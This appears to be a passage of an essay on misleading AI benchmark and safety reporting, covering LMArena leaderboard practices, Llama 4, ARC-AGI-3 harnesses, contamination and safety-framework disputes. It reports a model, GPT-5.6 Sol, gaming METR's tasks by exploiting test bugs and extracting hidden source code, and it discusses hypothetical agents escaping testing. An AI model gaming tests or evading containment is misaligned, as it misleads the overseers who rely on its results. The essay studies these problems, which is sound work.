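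LMArena replied that the confidence intervals of the two identical entries overlapped, so the difference was statistical noise. This is correct. The intervals extend about 21 points either way, which implies a standard deviation of nearly 11 points. With that much noise, two identical models would differ by 17 points or more about one time in four. But the reply doesn't answer the complaint, because a developer who keeps the higher score is exploiting that noise. The gap between the two larger models is harder to attribute to noise alone, so some of it was probably real.

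LMArena estimated that 50 private tests with 3,000 votes each would boost a score by about 11 points, and called such boosts minimal. Noise shrinks with the square root of the number of votes, so with 1,000 votes per test the boost would be about 19 points. How much a boost matters depends on how close the competitors are. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first model on the leaderboard beat the 20th in only 58% of the votes between them. That implies a gap of about 56 points, or three points per place on average, so an 11-point boost could be worth three or four places.

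LMArena argues more convincingly that the excess from choosing a lucky result shrinks after release, because new users' votes don't depend on that luck. If a model gained 20 lucky points over 2,000 private votes, and the leaderboard pools old and new votes, the excess falls to 10 points after 2,000 new votes and to two points after 18,000. If the leaderboard counts only the new votes, the excess disappears immediately, on average. At the time, however, LMArena could announce a score once a model had received 2,000 votes since the beginning of testing. The score announced on launch day, when most people hear it, could therefore be based on the same votes that had led the developer to choose the model.

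LMArena also argued that private testing benefits everyone by helping developers find their best models. This is true to the extent that the gain in score reflects real differences between the models. Even then, the winner is the version that the leaderboard's visitors like best, which may not be the best for other work. Singh and colleagues note that developers often finish with several candidates that are good at different things, and they can use a clear lead on the leaderboard to choose between them.

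Developers also benefit from private variants by collecting users' questions. Cohere's share of the questions rose from 5.9% with one variant to 19.4% with three. When Singh and colleagues made such data 70% of a small model's training mix, its win rate on a related test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, while its score on a general knowledge test fell slightly. LMArena pointed out that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions judged by a language model, so the result may not carry over to human votes.

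#### Who knew the rules, and how they changed

Singh and colleagues wrote that LMArena had an unstated policy of letting developers test models privately and withdraw scores, and that this favoured a few large companies. LMArena replied that it had published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many variants as the system could handle. It had helped Cohere test nine models before release in the first months of 2025, two to three times as many as it had for OpenAI or xAI.

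Both sides have a point. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* did allow anonymous tests of unreleased models. But in its reply, LMArena promised that a future version would "explicitly state" that developers could test multiple variants, which suggests the earlier one had not made this clear. Academic laboratories may have been absent because they knew less about the rules, or because they had fewer models to test.

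Singh and colleagues asked LMArena to publish every score permanently, including those of private variants, and to limit how many variants a developer could test at once, for example to three. LMArena adopted neither proposal. It first planned that if a developer had tested more than 10 models in parallel, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. The rules that LMArena (2025) published in September dropped the 10-model threshold. Under these rules, any score that includes pre-release votes is marked as preliminary until "enough" new votes have arrived. The rules also openly allow multiple private variants.

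The rules Arena (2026) published in April keep both provisions. A developer that wants a model's score to appear early on the site must now confirm in writing that the model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can test it again. A developer can't stop the test of a public model once it has begun, but can still withdraw a private model. The preliminary mark is a warning to wait for more votes. It doesn't show how many variants the developer tried, so readers can't correct the early score themselves.

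### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, in April 2025. A different version of Maverick, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", which Meta had not released, took second place on the leaderboard, just behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison told The Verge that the ranking had really impressed him and that he was kicking himself for not reading the small print.

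Two accusations then spread together. One was that Meta had used a special version of Llama 4 to get its leaderboard score. The other came from an anonymous poster who claimed to have resigned from the project, and whose post is reproduced in Neowin's *Meta pushes back on Llama 4 benchmark cheating allegations*. The poster's claim, which nobody has publicly verified, was that Meta's leadership had suggested mixing test questions into the later stages of training to produce acceptable scores.

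Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led generative AI at Meta, denied the second accusation, that Meta had trained on test sets. VentureBeat's *Meta defends Llama 4 release against reports of mixed quality, blames bugs* quotes his response: "that's simply not true and we would never do that". He attributed the uneven quality that users had noticed to early faults in the services running the models. He did not deny that a special version had earned the leaderboard score. Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* reports that Meta told The Verge that the entry was a version optimised for chat and that the company experimented with many variants. Heise adds that the leaderboard's rules did not expressly forbid customised models and that Meta had used the correct name, but had not pointed out that the result did not apply to the freely available model.

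LMArena agreed with the critics. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) on 8 April, it wrote that Meta's interpretation of its policy "did not match what we expect" of developers, and that Meta should have made clear that it had customised the model to appeal to human voters. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the model's contests and added the released version to the leaderboard.

The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reported that the released version was in 32nd place by 12 April, but cautioned that the differences between models were often marginal. Luck is still unlikely to explain the whole fall. With a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of 27 identical models would score about 20 points above their average by chance. At the later spacing of three points per place, that would account for about seven of the 30 places lost. The customisation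 probably explains most of the fall.

In January 2026, Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the "results were fudged a little bit" (Heikkilä, *Computer scientist Yann LeCun*). Heikkilä paraphrases him as adding that the team used different models for different benchmarks to get better results. Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* puts that paraphrase in quotation marks as if it were LeCun's own wording. LeCun also said that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was very upset and lost confidence in everyone involved.

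Publishing only the best result on each test can mislead even when the scores contain no noise. Suppose one version of a model scores 80 in conversation and 60 in mathematics, while another scores 65 and 75, so each averages 70. If the developer publishes 80 for conversation and 75 for mathematics as one model's results, both scores are real, but no version has the implied average of 77.5.

LeCun's senior position at Meta gives his account weight, but he was leaving after disagreements with Meta and raising money for his own company. He seems to have worked outside the unit that built Llama 4, and it is unclear from the interview how he learned what its staff had done or which benchmarks he meant. His account also doesn't contradict Al-Dahle's denial, since a team can use several versions of a model without training any of them on test questions.

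#### Which definitions the case meets

Meta's second-place rank was misreporting, at least for readers who thought it described the model they could download. On the known facts it was not a lie, because the experimental version earned that rank under its own name. The mechanism was pragmatic distortion, since the label was visible but easy to overlook, though Meta's failure to disclose the customisation was also an omission.

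Under Carson's definition, Meta deceived readers only if it intended them to believe that the released model was about second best and did not believe this itself. There is good evidence that Meta wanted to impress readers, since it would have had little reason to submit a special version if it had been certain that they would admire the ordinary one. But Meta could have wanted a high rank without wanting readers to confuse the two models, and the word "Experimental" gives it some defence. With 27 private variants, Meta certainly had the means to measure how the released version would do, but it is unknown whether it did. Deception in Carson's sense is therefore likely but unproved.

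Park and colleagues' definition is easier to satisfy, because it requires only that the reporter regularly causes false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth. A single leaderboard entry is weak evidence of a regular practice. Choosing a different version for each benchmark would be much stronger evidence, so whether Meta meets this definition depends largely on LeCun's account. The public record does not establish strategic deception as Shi and colleagues define it, which would require evidence that someone at Meta recognised that a misleading impression would help and chose the entry for that reason. Internal messages could settle whether anyone did.

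Zuckerberg's reaction makes it harder to say what "Meta" believed. If he was upset because he had not known, then the head of the company and the people who chose the entry had different beliefs, and the result of Lackey's test depends on which of them counts as an operative member. But he may equally have been upset by the model's poor reception.

### Why identical entries pay

A developer doesn't need private testing to profit from luck. It can release several copies of one model, or several nearly identical versions, and let them all compete in public. Hays and colleagues call such copies clones. In their model, a developer cares about having the top entry on some leaderboard, which may cover all models or only a group such as open-weight or inexpensive ones. Its weaker entries cost it nothing. They also assume that every vote follows the Bradley–Terry model, in which a model of quality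 *R*₁ beats one of quality *R*₂ with probability

e^(*R*₁) / (e^(*R*₁) + e^(*R*₂)).

This favours the existing leaderboard, because its formula is then exactly right and only the limited number of votes can cause mistakes.

Submitting a clone has two effects. The first, which Hays and colleagues call the lottery-ticket effect, is that the clone draws its own set of votes, so the developer gets another chance at a lucky score. Suppose 10 developers each enter one equally good model. Each has a 10% chance of coming first. If one developer enters five copies of its model instead of one, it holds five of the 14 entries and its chance rises to 36%. With enough copies, it could bring its chance as close to 100% as it liked.

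The second is the new-competitor effect. The clone also competes against every existing model, including the original, and those extra votes change everyone's rating, which might backfire on the developer. When every pair of models receives the same number of votes, the Bradley–Terry ranking is the same as a ranking by total wins. Suppose model A leads its rival B by three wins, and A's developer adds a clone. A and B are each compared with the clone in 30 votes, and by chance A wins 13 and B wins 17. B has gained four wins on A and now leads by one. The effect can just as easily help A.

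Submitting a copy of a model gives its developer another chance at first place, which always helps, but it also adds a competitor, which may help or hurt. Hays and colleagues prove that the extra chance outweighs any harm when there are enough models and votes, provided the developer's model has a real but uncertain chance of coming first on leaderboards that matter to the developer. A copy doesn't help if the model can't win or is already sure to win. With unlimited votes, the ranking would be certain, so copies would be useless.

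A simulation estimated how much clones might help in practice by treating the leaderboards' published ratings from 1 January 2026 as the true ratings and generating new votes from them. On the leaderboards for coding, expert questions and long conversations, where each pair of models had fewer than 30 votes on average, a single clone raised some models by about eight places. Gains were much smaller on the general text leaderboard, which had more votes per pair. The very best and very worst models gained almost nothing, partly because ratings are less crowded at the extremes and partly because a leader has little room to rise. The large gains in the middle of the ranking illustrate the problem but don't directly test the theorem, which concerns first place.

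#### Making developers choose first

Hays and colleagues propose a rule called You-Rank-We-Rank. Each developer submits its models with a ranking of them. The leaderboard computes ratings as usual, then caps each model's rating at the lowest rating among the models its developer ranked above it.

The two identical Cohere entries show how this works. Suppose Cohere had entered both publicly and ranked one first, without knowing which would score higher. If its first choice had scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, neither rating would change. If the scores had been reversed, the correction would lower the second choice's rating from 1,069 to 1,052. Cohere's best corrected rating is therefore always that of its first choice. Because the first choice is equally likely to be the lucky copy or the unlucky one, that rating averages the same as if Cohere had entered the model once. Under the existing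 rule, Cohere would keep 1,069 either way.

This removes the lottery-ticket effect without requiring the leaderboard to identify clones, which would be difficult because a developer can make trivial changes to a copy. The new-competitor effect remains, but Hays and colleagues show that the new rule limits a developer's gain from cloning to the order of 1/√*s*, where *s* is the number of votes per pair of models. Quadrupling the votes halves the limit. Gain here means the developer's chance of coming first, weighted by how much it values each leaderboard, so the limit does not translate directly into rating points or places. The proof also contains a term that shrinks only as the number of models grows, so the guarantee is for large leaderboards. In the simulations, the average gain from cloning under the new rule was close to zero, though a few models still rose by about two places.

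The result assumes that all voters share the same underlying preferences, every pair of models receives the same number of votes, no two models are too far apart in quality, and all models enter at once. It holds even if developers rank their models incorrectly, because a wrong order gives a clone no advantage.

If developers rank their models correctly, the new rule cannot increase the largest error in any rating. But if a developer puts a poor model first, the rule lowers the ratings of its better models, and more votes won't fix this. In the simulations, the new rule still produced a more accurate ranking than the old one unless the developers' rankings were very noisy.

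Developers may also have a reason to misrank. Suppose a company has a closed model that is slightly better than its open one, and it has no hope of winning overall but a good chance of winning among open models. If it ranks the closed model first, an unlucky score for that model would pull the open one down too. It does better to put the open model first, although this is false. Hays and colleagues offer two variants of the rule:

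- One applies the developer's order only when the models' confidence intervals overlap, so that with enough votes the ranking becomes correct whatever the developers submitted.
- The other applies the correction separately within each leaderboard. If every developer enters each model once, none can then gain by misranking its models, but two models may appear in a different order on different leaderboards.

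Neither variant stops a developer that can enter models one at a time. The developer could submit a copy, see its score, then submit another and rank it above the first, and continue until a copy scored high by chance. Models do arrive one at a time on real leaderboards, so for either variant to work, the developer would have to fix its ranking before it saw any votes. Arena's rules of April 2026 do not require developers to rank their models.

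Private testing does not have to undermine the new rule. Hays and colleagues recommend it as a way for developers to learn which of their models is best, provided the leaderboard discards the votes from those tests and rates the released models on new votes. A developer testing a model on its own computers could follow the same principle by naming in advance the run that will count. Outsiders would still have to trust that the developer had not run the test before then.

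## Changed tests, shifted definitions and invented figures

A developer that announces in advance which run will count cannot pick a lucky score afterwards, but readers may still misunderstand what the score measures. The developer also chooses the software around the model, the meaning of words such as "solved" and "revenue", and the material the model trains on. Some of these choices are defensible and need only a clear label. At the other extreme, someone reports a number that did not come from any test or set of accounts.

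### The conditions of the test

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple turn-based games without instructions. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, built it to test how efficiently an AI system can work out something unfamiliar. People can solve every game, and a model's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with them. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and claimed in its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, that the model had saturated the benchmark with a score of 99.9%. The foundation published its own results the same day in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which reported that Astra had scored 99.9% on one harness and 62.7% on another.

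The harnesses differ in what they let the model remember. OpenAI had complained about the official one in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). That harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest part of the record once it grew too long. The model could see its recent moves and some brief notes but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game afresh each turn. ARC Prize's Standard harness lets a model carry forward the notes it chooses to keep. Its Provider Adapter harness preserves the reasoning itself and condenses a long record into a summary, which OpenAI calls compaction. ARC Prize ran Astra on both at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts:

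| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored far higher with the Provider Adapter at no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness at maximum effort. The 99.9% run cost about $19,000 and the 62.7% run about $26,000, so higher spending does not explain the higher score.

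As with Claude Opus 4.5's two coding scores, the right figure depends on the reader. It is 62.7% for someone comparing models and 99.9% for a customer who switches on both settings in OpenAI's programming interface, at least on games like these. ARC Prize's co-founder François Chollet had already accepted tests with such settings when he replied to OpenAI's July results. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* quotes him as ruling out harnesses made to solve the benchmark but allowing general settings available to every user, provided developers clearly report the settings and the cost.

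OpenAI partly met that condition. It explained in a footnote to the 99.9% that Astra had run on its own harness with two changed settings, which did not specifically target ARC-AGI-3. But it left out the 62.7%, and it listed 7.8% for its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in the same table row as the 99.9%. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's 7.8% came from the Standard harness, so the row compares two models under different conditions. Many outlets repeated the comparison without this caveat, and TNW admits it was one of them.

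The row makes Astra appear to have scored 92 points higher than Sol, but the gap on the Standard harness was 55 points. In July, OpenAI had measured Sol at 38.3% with its preferred settings. That would make the gap about 62 points, although this Sol score came from the public games and Astra's from games that ARC Prize keeps hidden. The weakened competitor was OpenAI's own earlier model, and OpenAI had argued five weeks before the launch that Sol's official score was too low. OpenAI may have used 7.8% for Sol because that was the official result. Printing Astra's Standard score of 62.7% beside the 99.9% would have prevented the misunderstanding.

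According to TNW, OpenAI declared the era of artificial general intelligence (AGI) based on the score. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It called Astra's results a major milestone but did not claim that Astra was AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

#### Figures that changed after publication

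OpenAI's tables give each model's highest score at any level of effort, which is a mild form of publishing only the best result. On ARC-AGI-3, this made Astra's published score 1.3 points higher than its score at maximum effort. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, reports that a draft sent to journalists before the launch gave 98.6%, which matches ARC Prize's run at maximum effort. OpenAI told her that such adjustments between draft and final version were normal.

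Forlini also compared archived copies of the announcement and found that five measures had changed on launch day. Astra's listed hallucination rate on an internal test fell from 4.2% to 2%, then returned to 4.2% by the next day. Astra's score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, stayed at 97.6%, while the score listed for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 went from 87.8% to 78%, then to 83%. OpenAI also raised Sol's score on one cybersecurity test from 5.5% to 11.5%, then said it might reverse the change because the higher score reflected a reasoning level it did not sell. Some changes helped OpenAI's competitors, including higher scores for two Anthropic models on a health benchmark.

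OpenAI said that most results vary by a few percentage points with the version of the model, the harness and the particular run. This could explain the smaller changes, but is unlikely to explain a fall of nearly ten points in a rival's score. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, raised the possibility that companies rerun tests under different conditions until they get better numbers. They also complained that OpenAI's system card did not give the number of items in the hallucination test. That number matters because the change from 4.2% to 2% could easily be chance if the test had 100 questions, a difference of about two errors, but would be very unlikely to be chance if it had 5,000, a difference of 110 errors.

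Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, was not surprised by the changes, because developers often adjust the model and its settings in the last days before a launch. He would like companies to report what changed in the test when they revise a score, and a dated note under each table would be enough.

#### Sixty-four attempts against one

An earlier dispute concerned the number of attempts per question. According to *Did xAI lie about Grok 3's benchmarks* (2025), an OpenAI employee accused Elon Musk's company xAI in February 2025 of publishing misleading results for its model Grok 3 on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition. The dispute was over cons@64, a method in which a model answers each question 64 times and the evaluator marks only its most frequent answer. If a model has a 40% chance of answering each question correctly and scatters its errors over many wrong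 answers, it will be marked correct on almost every question under cons@64, but will score about 40% on a test that allows a single attempt.

The objection was that xAI had compared its own cons@64 scores with OpenAI's single-attempt scores. Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy* gives single-attempt scores of 77.3 for Grok 3 and 82 for Grok 3 mini, against 86.6 for OpenAI's o3-mini at its high setting, so both xAI models were behind on equal terms. Because xAI had included its single-attempt scores in the announcement, the comparison was pragmatic distortion rather than omission.

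Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, replied that the company was copying how OpenAI presents its results. His reply is relevant to whether xAI intended to mislead, because a company that follows what it believes is common practice may expect readers to know that practice too. It doesn't make the comparison fairer, though. The chart would have been honest if xAI had scored every model in it by the same method.

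### The definition of the figure

Evaluators can get very different results from the same test, depending on what they count as a success. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) published three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol in June because the model often cheated by exploiting bugs in the test or using methods that the task forbade. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

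| How METR scored the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, cheats on five and fails two. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success, and 60% if the cheated attempts are excluded, but the last figure uses only half the data. For Sol, excluding cheated attempts left METR without any results for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, which is why the interval is so wide.

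A manager deciding how long a job to give Sol should probably rely on the lowest estimate, because a result obtained by cheating is useless. That estimate may be too low for someone assessing how dangerous the model could be, since Sol might have honestly solved some of the tasks it cheated on if it had not found a shortcut. METR does not consider any of the three estimates a robust measurement. It relied partly on other test scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend to judge that Sol was not far beyond other leading models.

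An evaluator could have published only "over 270 hours" to impress investors or only "11.3 hours" to reassure regulators, and either figure would have been correct under its own definition. METR avoided misleading readers by publishing all three figures with their scoring rules. It also disclosed the terms of its access. OpenAI reviewed the post and could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on confidential information. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions, but because of these terms it advises against treating the evaluation as formal oversight.

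Revenue figures also depend on definitions. Suppose a company's monthly revenue rises steadily from $1 million in January to $5 million in December. Its revenue for the year is $36 million, but multiplying December's revenue by twelve gives an annualised run rate of $60 million. If $1 million of December's revenue was a one-off installation fee, its annual recurring revenue, which counts only income that should repeat, is $48 million. The total may also depend on whether the company includes the share kept by a partner that sells its product.

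An investor who hears "revenue of $60 million" will probably assume that the company received that much in a year. The headline would be honest if it called the figure a run rate based on December's revenue, and if the company gave the year's actual revenue alongside it. The run rate would still assume that December was typical, so a company that had just finished a large contract, or whose customers spend most before the holidays, would have to mention that too.

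Disclosing a metric's definition helps only if the company used that definition to calculate the figure. In an indictment unsealed in September 2024, a US grand jury accused Baba Nadimpalli, founder of the AI start-up SKAEL, of misleading investors about the company's revenue and annual recurring revenue, among other figures. He allegedly raised over $40 million while doing so, according to *Founder And Former CEO Of Artificial Intelligence Start-Up SKAEL Charged*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California. The alleged fraud goes well beyond choosing an unusually generous definition.

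### Questions the model has seen before

Contamination makes a test easier without changing how it looks. Suppose a model can solve 60% of a test's questions when they are new to it. If a fifth of the questions were in its training data, and it answers 95% of those correctly, it will score 67%. The extra seven points would disappear on a new test of the same difficulty.

The most direct way to detect whether a model was trained on test questions is to search its training data for them. Usually only the developer can do this, and the search can miss reworded questions. Some benchmark designers put a unique string of characters in their files so that developers can find the files and remove them from training data, but this works only if developers cooperate.

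Outsiders can instead write new questions and see whether scores fall. OpenAI did this itself for Astra with ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI acknowledged concerns that its models' training data might have included some of those flaws, so it built a second version from flaws reported between June and August 2026. Astra scored 100% on the original test and 39% on the new one, while Sol's score fell from 78.5% to 5.5%.

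Contamination may not explain all of this fall, because the new flaws may be harder to exploit. Running both tests on a model whose training ended before any of the flaws became public could separate the two explanations. Neither set could have leaked into that model's training, so any difference between its scores would come from the tests. Astra's lead over Sol on the new set is better evidence of progress than its perfect score on the old one.

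A benchmark's operator can also keep some questions hidden and compare scores on the hidden and public ones. ARC Prize does this under its official testing policy, and it also tracks how the gap between the two scores changes over time. It calls its main hidden set "semi-private" because the questions have to pass through the developers' computers during a test, and it requires developers not to retain the questions.

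These gaps can be hard to interpret. ARC Prize expects models to do better on the hidden games of ARC-AGI-3 than on the public ones, which it considers harder. With the official harness, Sol instead scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the hidden ones. Exposure to the public games would produce that pattern. But the difference is well within the 15 points that ARC Prize tolerates when it verifies a submission, and at such low scores a few lucky games could explain it.

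#### Where preparation ends

Developers have good reason to prepare for tests that customers will look at. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), four leading laboratories reported scores on ARC Prize's benchmarks in their model cards in 2025. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, model what such competition does to investment. Each developer divides its spending among capabilities such as mathematics and coding, and its payoff is

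(weighted chance of beating a rival, averaged over all rivals and capabilities) − (cost of the investment).

Under the Bradley–Terry formula that leaderboards use, a small improvement raises a model's chance of beating a given rival in proportion to *P*(1 − *P*), where *P* is its current chance. This product is 0.25 when the two models are equal and 0.09 when one wins 90% of the time, so the same improvement raises the chance of winning nearly three times as much between equals. In data from LMArena and OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models, Raman and colleagues find that developers improve most where they lag behind competitors. The top of the leaderboard gets more crowded over time, though developers keep their distinct strengths.

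In this model, a developer can raise its score only by improving its product, so all preparation is legitimate. If the developer could also raise its score by contaminating the test, it would gain just as much under the same formula, and a crowded leaderboard would make the temptation stronger. This extends the model, since Raman and colleagues do not study false scores.

A reasonable way to tell the two apart is to ask whether the improvement carries over to new questions of the kind the audience cares about. A model that learns more algebra will do better on new algebra problems. Training on thousands of invented puzzles in a benchmark's format may well help with new puzzles in that format, so the score would be an accurate measure of puzzle-solving but misleading as evidence of general intelligence. Training on the test questions themselves may not help even with new puzzles.

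A developer can also fit a model to a test without seeing any of the questions, by repeatedly submitting the model, checking its score and adjusting it. The developer learns a little more about the test from each score. ARC Prize therefore warns developers in its policy not to expect repeated feedback for improving their models.

To correct a contaminated score, a developer has to report a separate score on questions the model had not seen. Admitting the contamination isn't enough, because readers still won't know how many points to subtract. If the developer has no unseen questions, it can honestly say only that the result is unreliable.

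#### Who paid for FrontierMath

FrontierMath, compiled by the research organisation Epoch AI, was supposed to avoid this problem by using only unpublished questions. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25% on the benchmark, when earlier models had scored less than 2%. Fortune (2025) reported the following month that OpenAI had funded the benchmark and had apparently told Epoch not to disclose this until the day it unveiled o3. An Epoch contractor complained online that mathematicians who wrote problems for the test had not known about the funding.

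Epoch's Tamay Besiroglu replied that the agreement with OpenAI had prevented Epoch from disclosing the partnership earlier, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. He confirmed that OpenAI had access to many of the problems and solutions, but said it had not seen a separate set and had agreed verbally not to train on the material. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, believed the o3 score was legitimate but said Epoch could not vouch for it until it had finished its own evaluation.

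No public evidence shows that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems. But outsiders could not check the verbal agreement, and a developer could keep such a promise and still benefit from access, for instance by using the problems to choose between versions of its model. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower* reports that the released version of o3 later scored lower than OpenAI had first implied. The lower score doesn't prove contamination, because the model and the test conditions may both have differed from those in the demonstration.

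Funding from a developer does not necessarily compromise a benchmark. ARC Prize also accepts donations from AI laboratories, but it publishes the donors' names and gives them no privileged access to its hidden questions. If OpenAI had disclosed its funding and access when it announced the o3 score, readers could have decided how much to trust the result. They would have learned much more from a score from Epoch on the unseen problems.

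### Invented figures

Albert Saniger founded Nate, a shopping app that promised to complete purchases on any retailer's website with a single tap. He told investors that artificial intelligence completed the purchases. The US securities regulator's complaint (SEC, 2025) alleges that he told one investor during an early funding round that Nate's automation rate was above 90%. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges in an April 2025 press release, *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, that the true rate was "effectively zero percent". If both allegations are correct, the reporting gap was about 90 percentage points.

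Prosecutors say that hundreds of contractors in a call centre in the Philippines completed the purchases by hand, while users and investors believed that software was doing it. Saniger had bought AI technology from another company and hired data scientists to develop it, but according to the indictment it was never able to complete purchases consistently. In late 2021, as the holiday season approached, he allegedly had engineers write simpler programs, or bots, to handle some orders, although he had repeatedly told people that Nate did not use bots. Prosecutors say he raised more than $40 million, and the SEC's *Alberto Saniger Mantinan, a/k/a Albert Saniger* (2025) puts the figure at over $42 million.

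An internal dashboard showed the company's true automation rate. Prosecutors allege that Saniger restricted access to it, told employees to keep the rate secret and justified this by calling the data a trade secret. If so, most employees could have repeated his claim sincerely. Such concealment is also strong evidence of intent, because a founder who believed the automation rate was 90% would have had good reason to show investors the dashboard.

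Prosecutors allege that Saniger knew the true rate, whereas the SEC alleges that he "knew or recklessly disregarded" that the app did not use AI to complete purchases. The SEC's wording would also cover a founder who, like the careless executive, repeated a figure without caring whether it was true.

Saniger allegedly told investors that people stepped in only for "edge cases", the unusual orders that the software could not handle. A qualification like that could have made a somewhat inflated rate honest. But if people were completing nearly every order, no qualification could have made a rate above 90% honest, and he would have had to give a different number.

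Prosecutors charged Saniger with securities fraud and wire fraud, which each carry a maximum sentence of 20 years. The SEC's suit is a separate civil case. MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* (2025) reported his plea that December. He was free on a $250,000 bond that allowed him to live in Spain. The charges remain allegations, and the law presumes him innocent.

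## False or incomplete statements about safety

Nate's investors could have visited the call centre to learn how the company completed its purchases. Outsiders have much less chance of checking a developer's claim that it can contain a dangerous model during testing, because the developer usually designs the safety test, runs it and decides what to publish. If it publishes nothing, people may assume that the test went well.

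### Why an empty record proves little

A rival can rerun a public coding benchmark on a released model, but it can't test an unreleased model with safeguards off or search another company's records for incidents.

An empty record of safety incidents is the best possible one, and it looks the same whether the developer had no incidents, failed to notice them or withheld them. Missing capability scores are easier to spot because readers expect a new model to come with some, so a launch without any would raise questions. Suppose a developer's agents escape from testing 40 times in a year, and its staff notice 20 of the escapes and publish five. A more careful developer has 10 escapes, and notices and publishes them all. The more careful developer appears twice as dangerous, although it had a quarter as many escapes.

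The first developer could improve its public record further by monitoring its agents less. Customers don't know that it has anything to hide, so they can't punish its silence as they would in the model of certified scores.

Safety misreporting takes four main forms. A developer may falsely claim that it has a safeguard or complies with a rule. It may present a weak test as strong evidence. It may leave out a bad result or an incident, or report it late. Or it may overstate a danger to win favourable rules or hold back its rivals. The first three make the developer look safer than it is. Overstating a danger makes the technology look worse, though it may make the developer look more responsible.

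### GPT-5.3-Codex and OpenAI's framework

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out how the company will measure dangerous abilities and what protections it will apply at each level. GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in February 2026, was the first model OpenAI treated as "High" in cybersecurity. At that level, the framework calls for controls against theft of the model, safeguards against misuse before outside release, and safeguards against misalignment before large-scale use inside the company. A misaligned model does things its operators don't want, such as deceiving them or hiding what it can do.

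Fortune reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged OpenAI had gone ahead without the safeguards against misalignment. If the allegation is correct, OpenAI may also have broken SB 53, a California law that requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish.

OpenAI did not claim to have applied those safeguards. It argued that the framework didn't require them, because it had meant them for models that combine High cybersecurity ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to take many actions in a row without help. It had explained this in the model's system card and called the framework's wording ambiguous. A spokesperson told Fortune that OpenAI was confident it had complied with the law. OpenAI has no definitive test of long-range autonomy, so it relies on proxy evaluations, which measure related abilities. The model had shown no long-range autonomy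 in these evaluations, and the company's internal experts had confirmed this.

The Midas Project replied that OpenAI couldn't rule out such autonomy, since an earlier, weaker model already did very well on long independent tasks. It added that if the wording was unclear, OpenAI should have corrected it before the release. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that had campaigned for SB 53, told Fortune that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him.

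The two sides therefore agree on the High rating and disagree about what it required. OpenAI published its interpretation, which is evidence that it didn't intend to conceal anything. However, it did so when it released the model, so people who had read only the framework had reason to expect the safeguards. The company made a drafting error if its staff had always read the framework this way, but its claim of compliance was much less innocent if they adopted the reading after realising that the safeguards weren't ready. Internal messages from before the release might show which happened, but the public evidence does not. No authority appears to have ruled on the allegation.

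OpenAI also handled two uncertainties differently. It wasn't sure whether the model had reached the High level in cybersecurity, so it assumed as a precaution that the model had. It couldn't measure long-range autonomy directly, but there it accepted the proxy results and assumed that the model fell short. The proxy results gave it some evidence for the second judgement, but the strength of that evidence depends on how often the proxies would miss an autonomous model.

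### Clean results from weak tests

Suppose a model has a 50% chance of having long-range autonomy, and a proxy test detects it in 70% of the models that have it but also gives false alarms for 10% of those that don't. If the test finds nothing, there is still a 25% chance that the model has the ability. If the test detected 95% of the models that have it, that chance would fall to about 5%. A system card that reports "no evidence of long-range autonomy" would be accurate in both cases, so readers need to know how sensitive the test is.

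The number of trials matters too. If a developer runs 100 tests and no model escapes, the true escape rate could still be as high as 3% at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, a million later runs would produce about 30,000 escapes.

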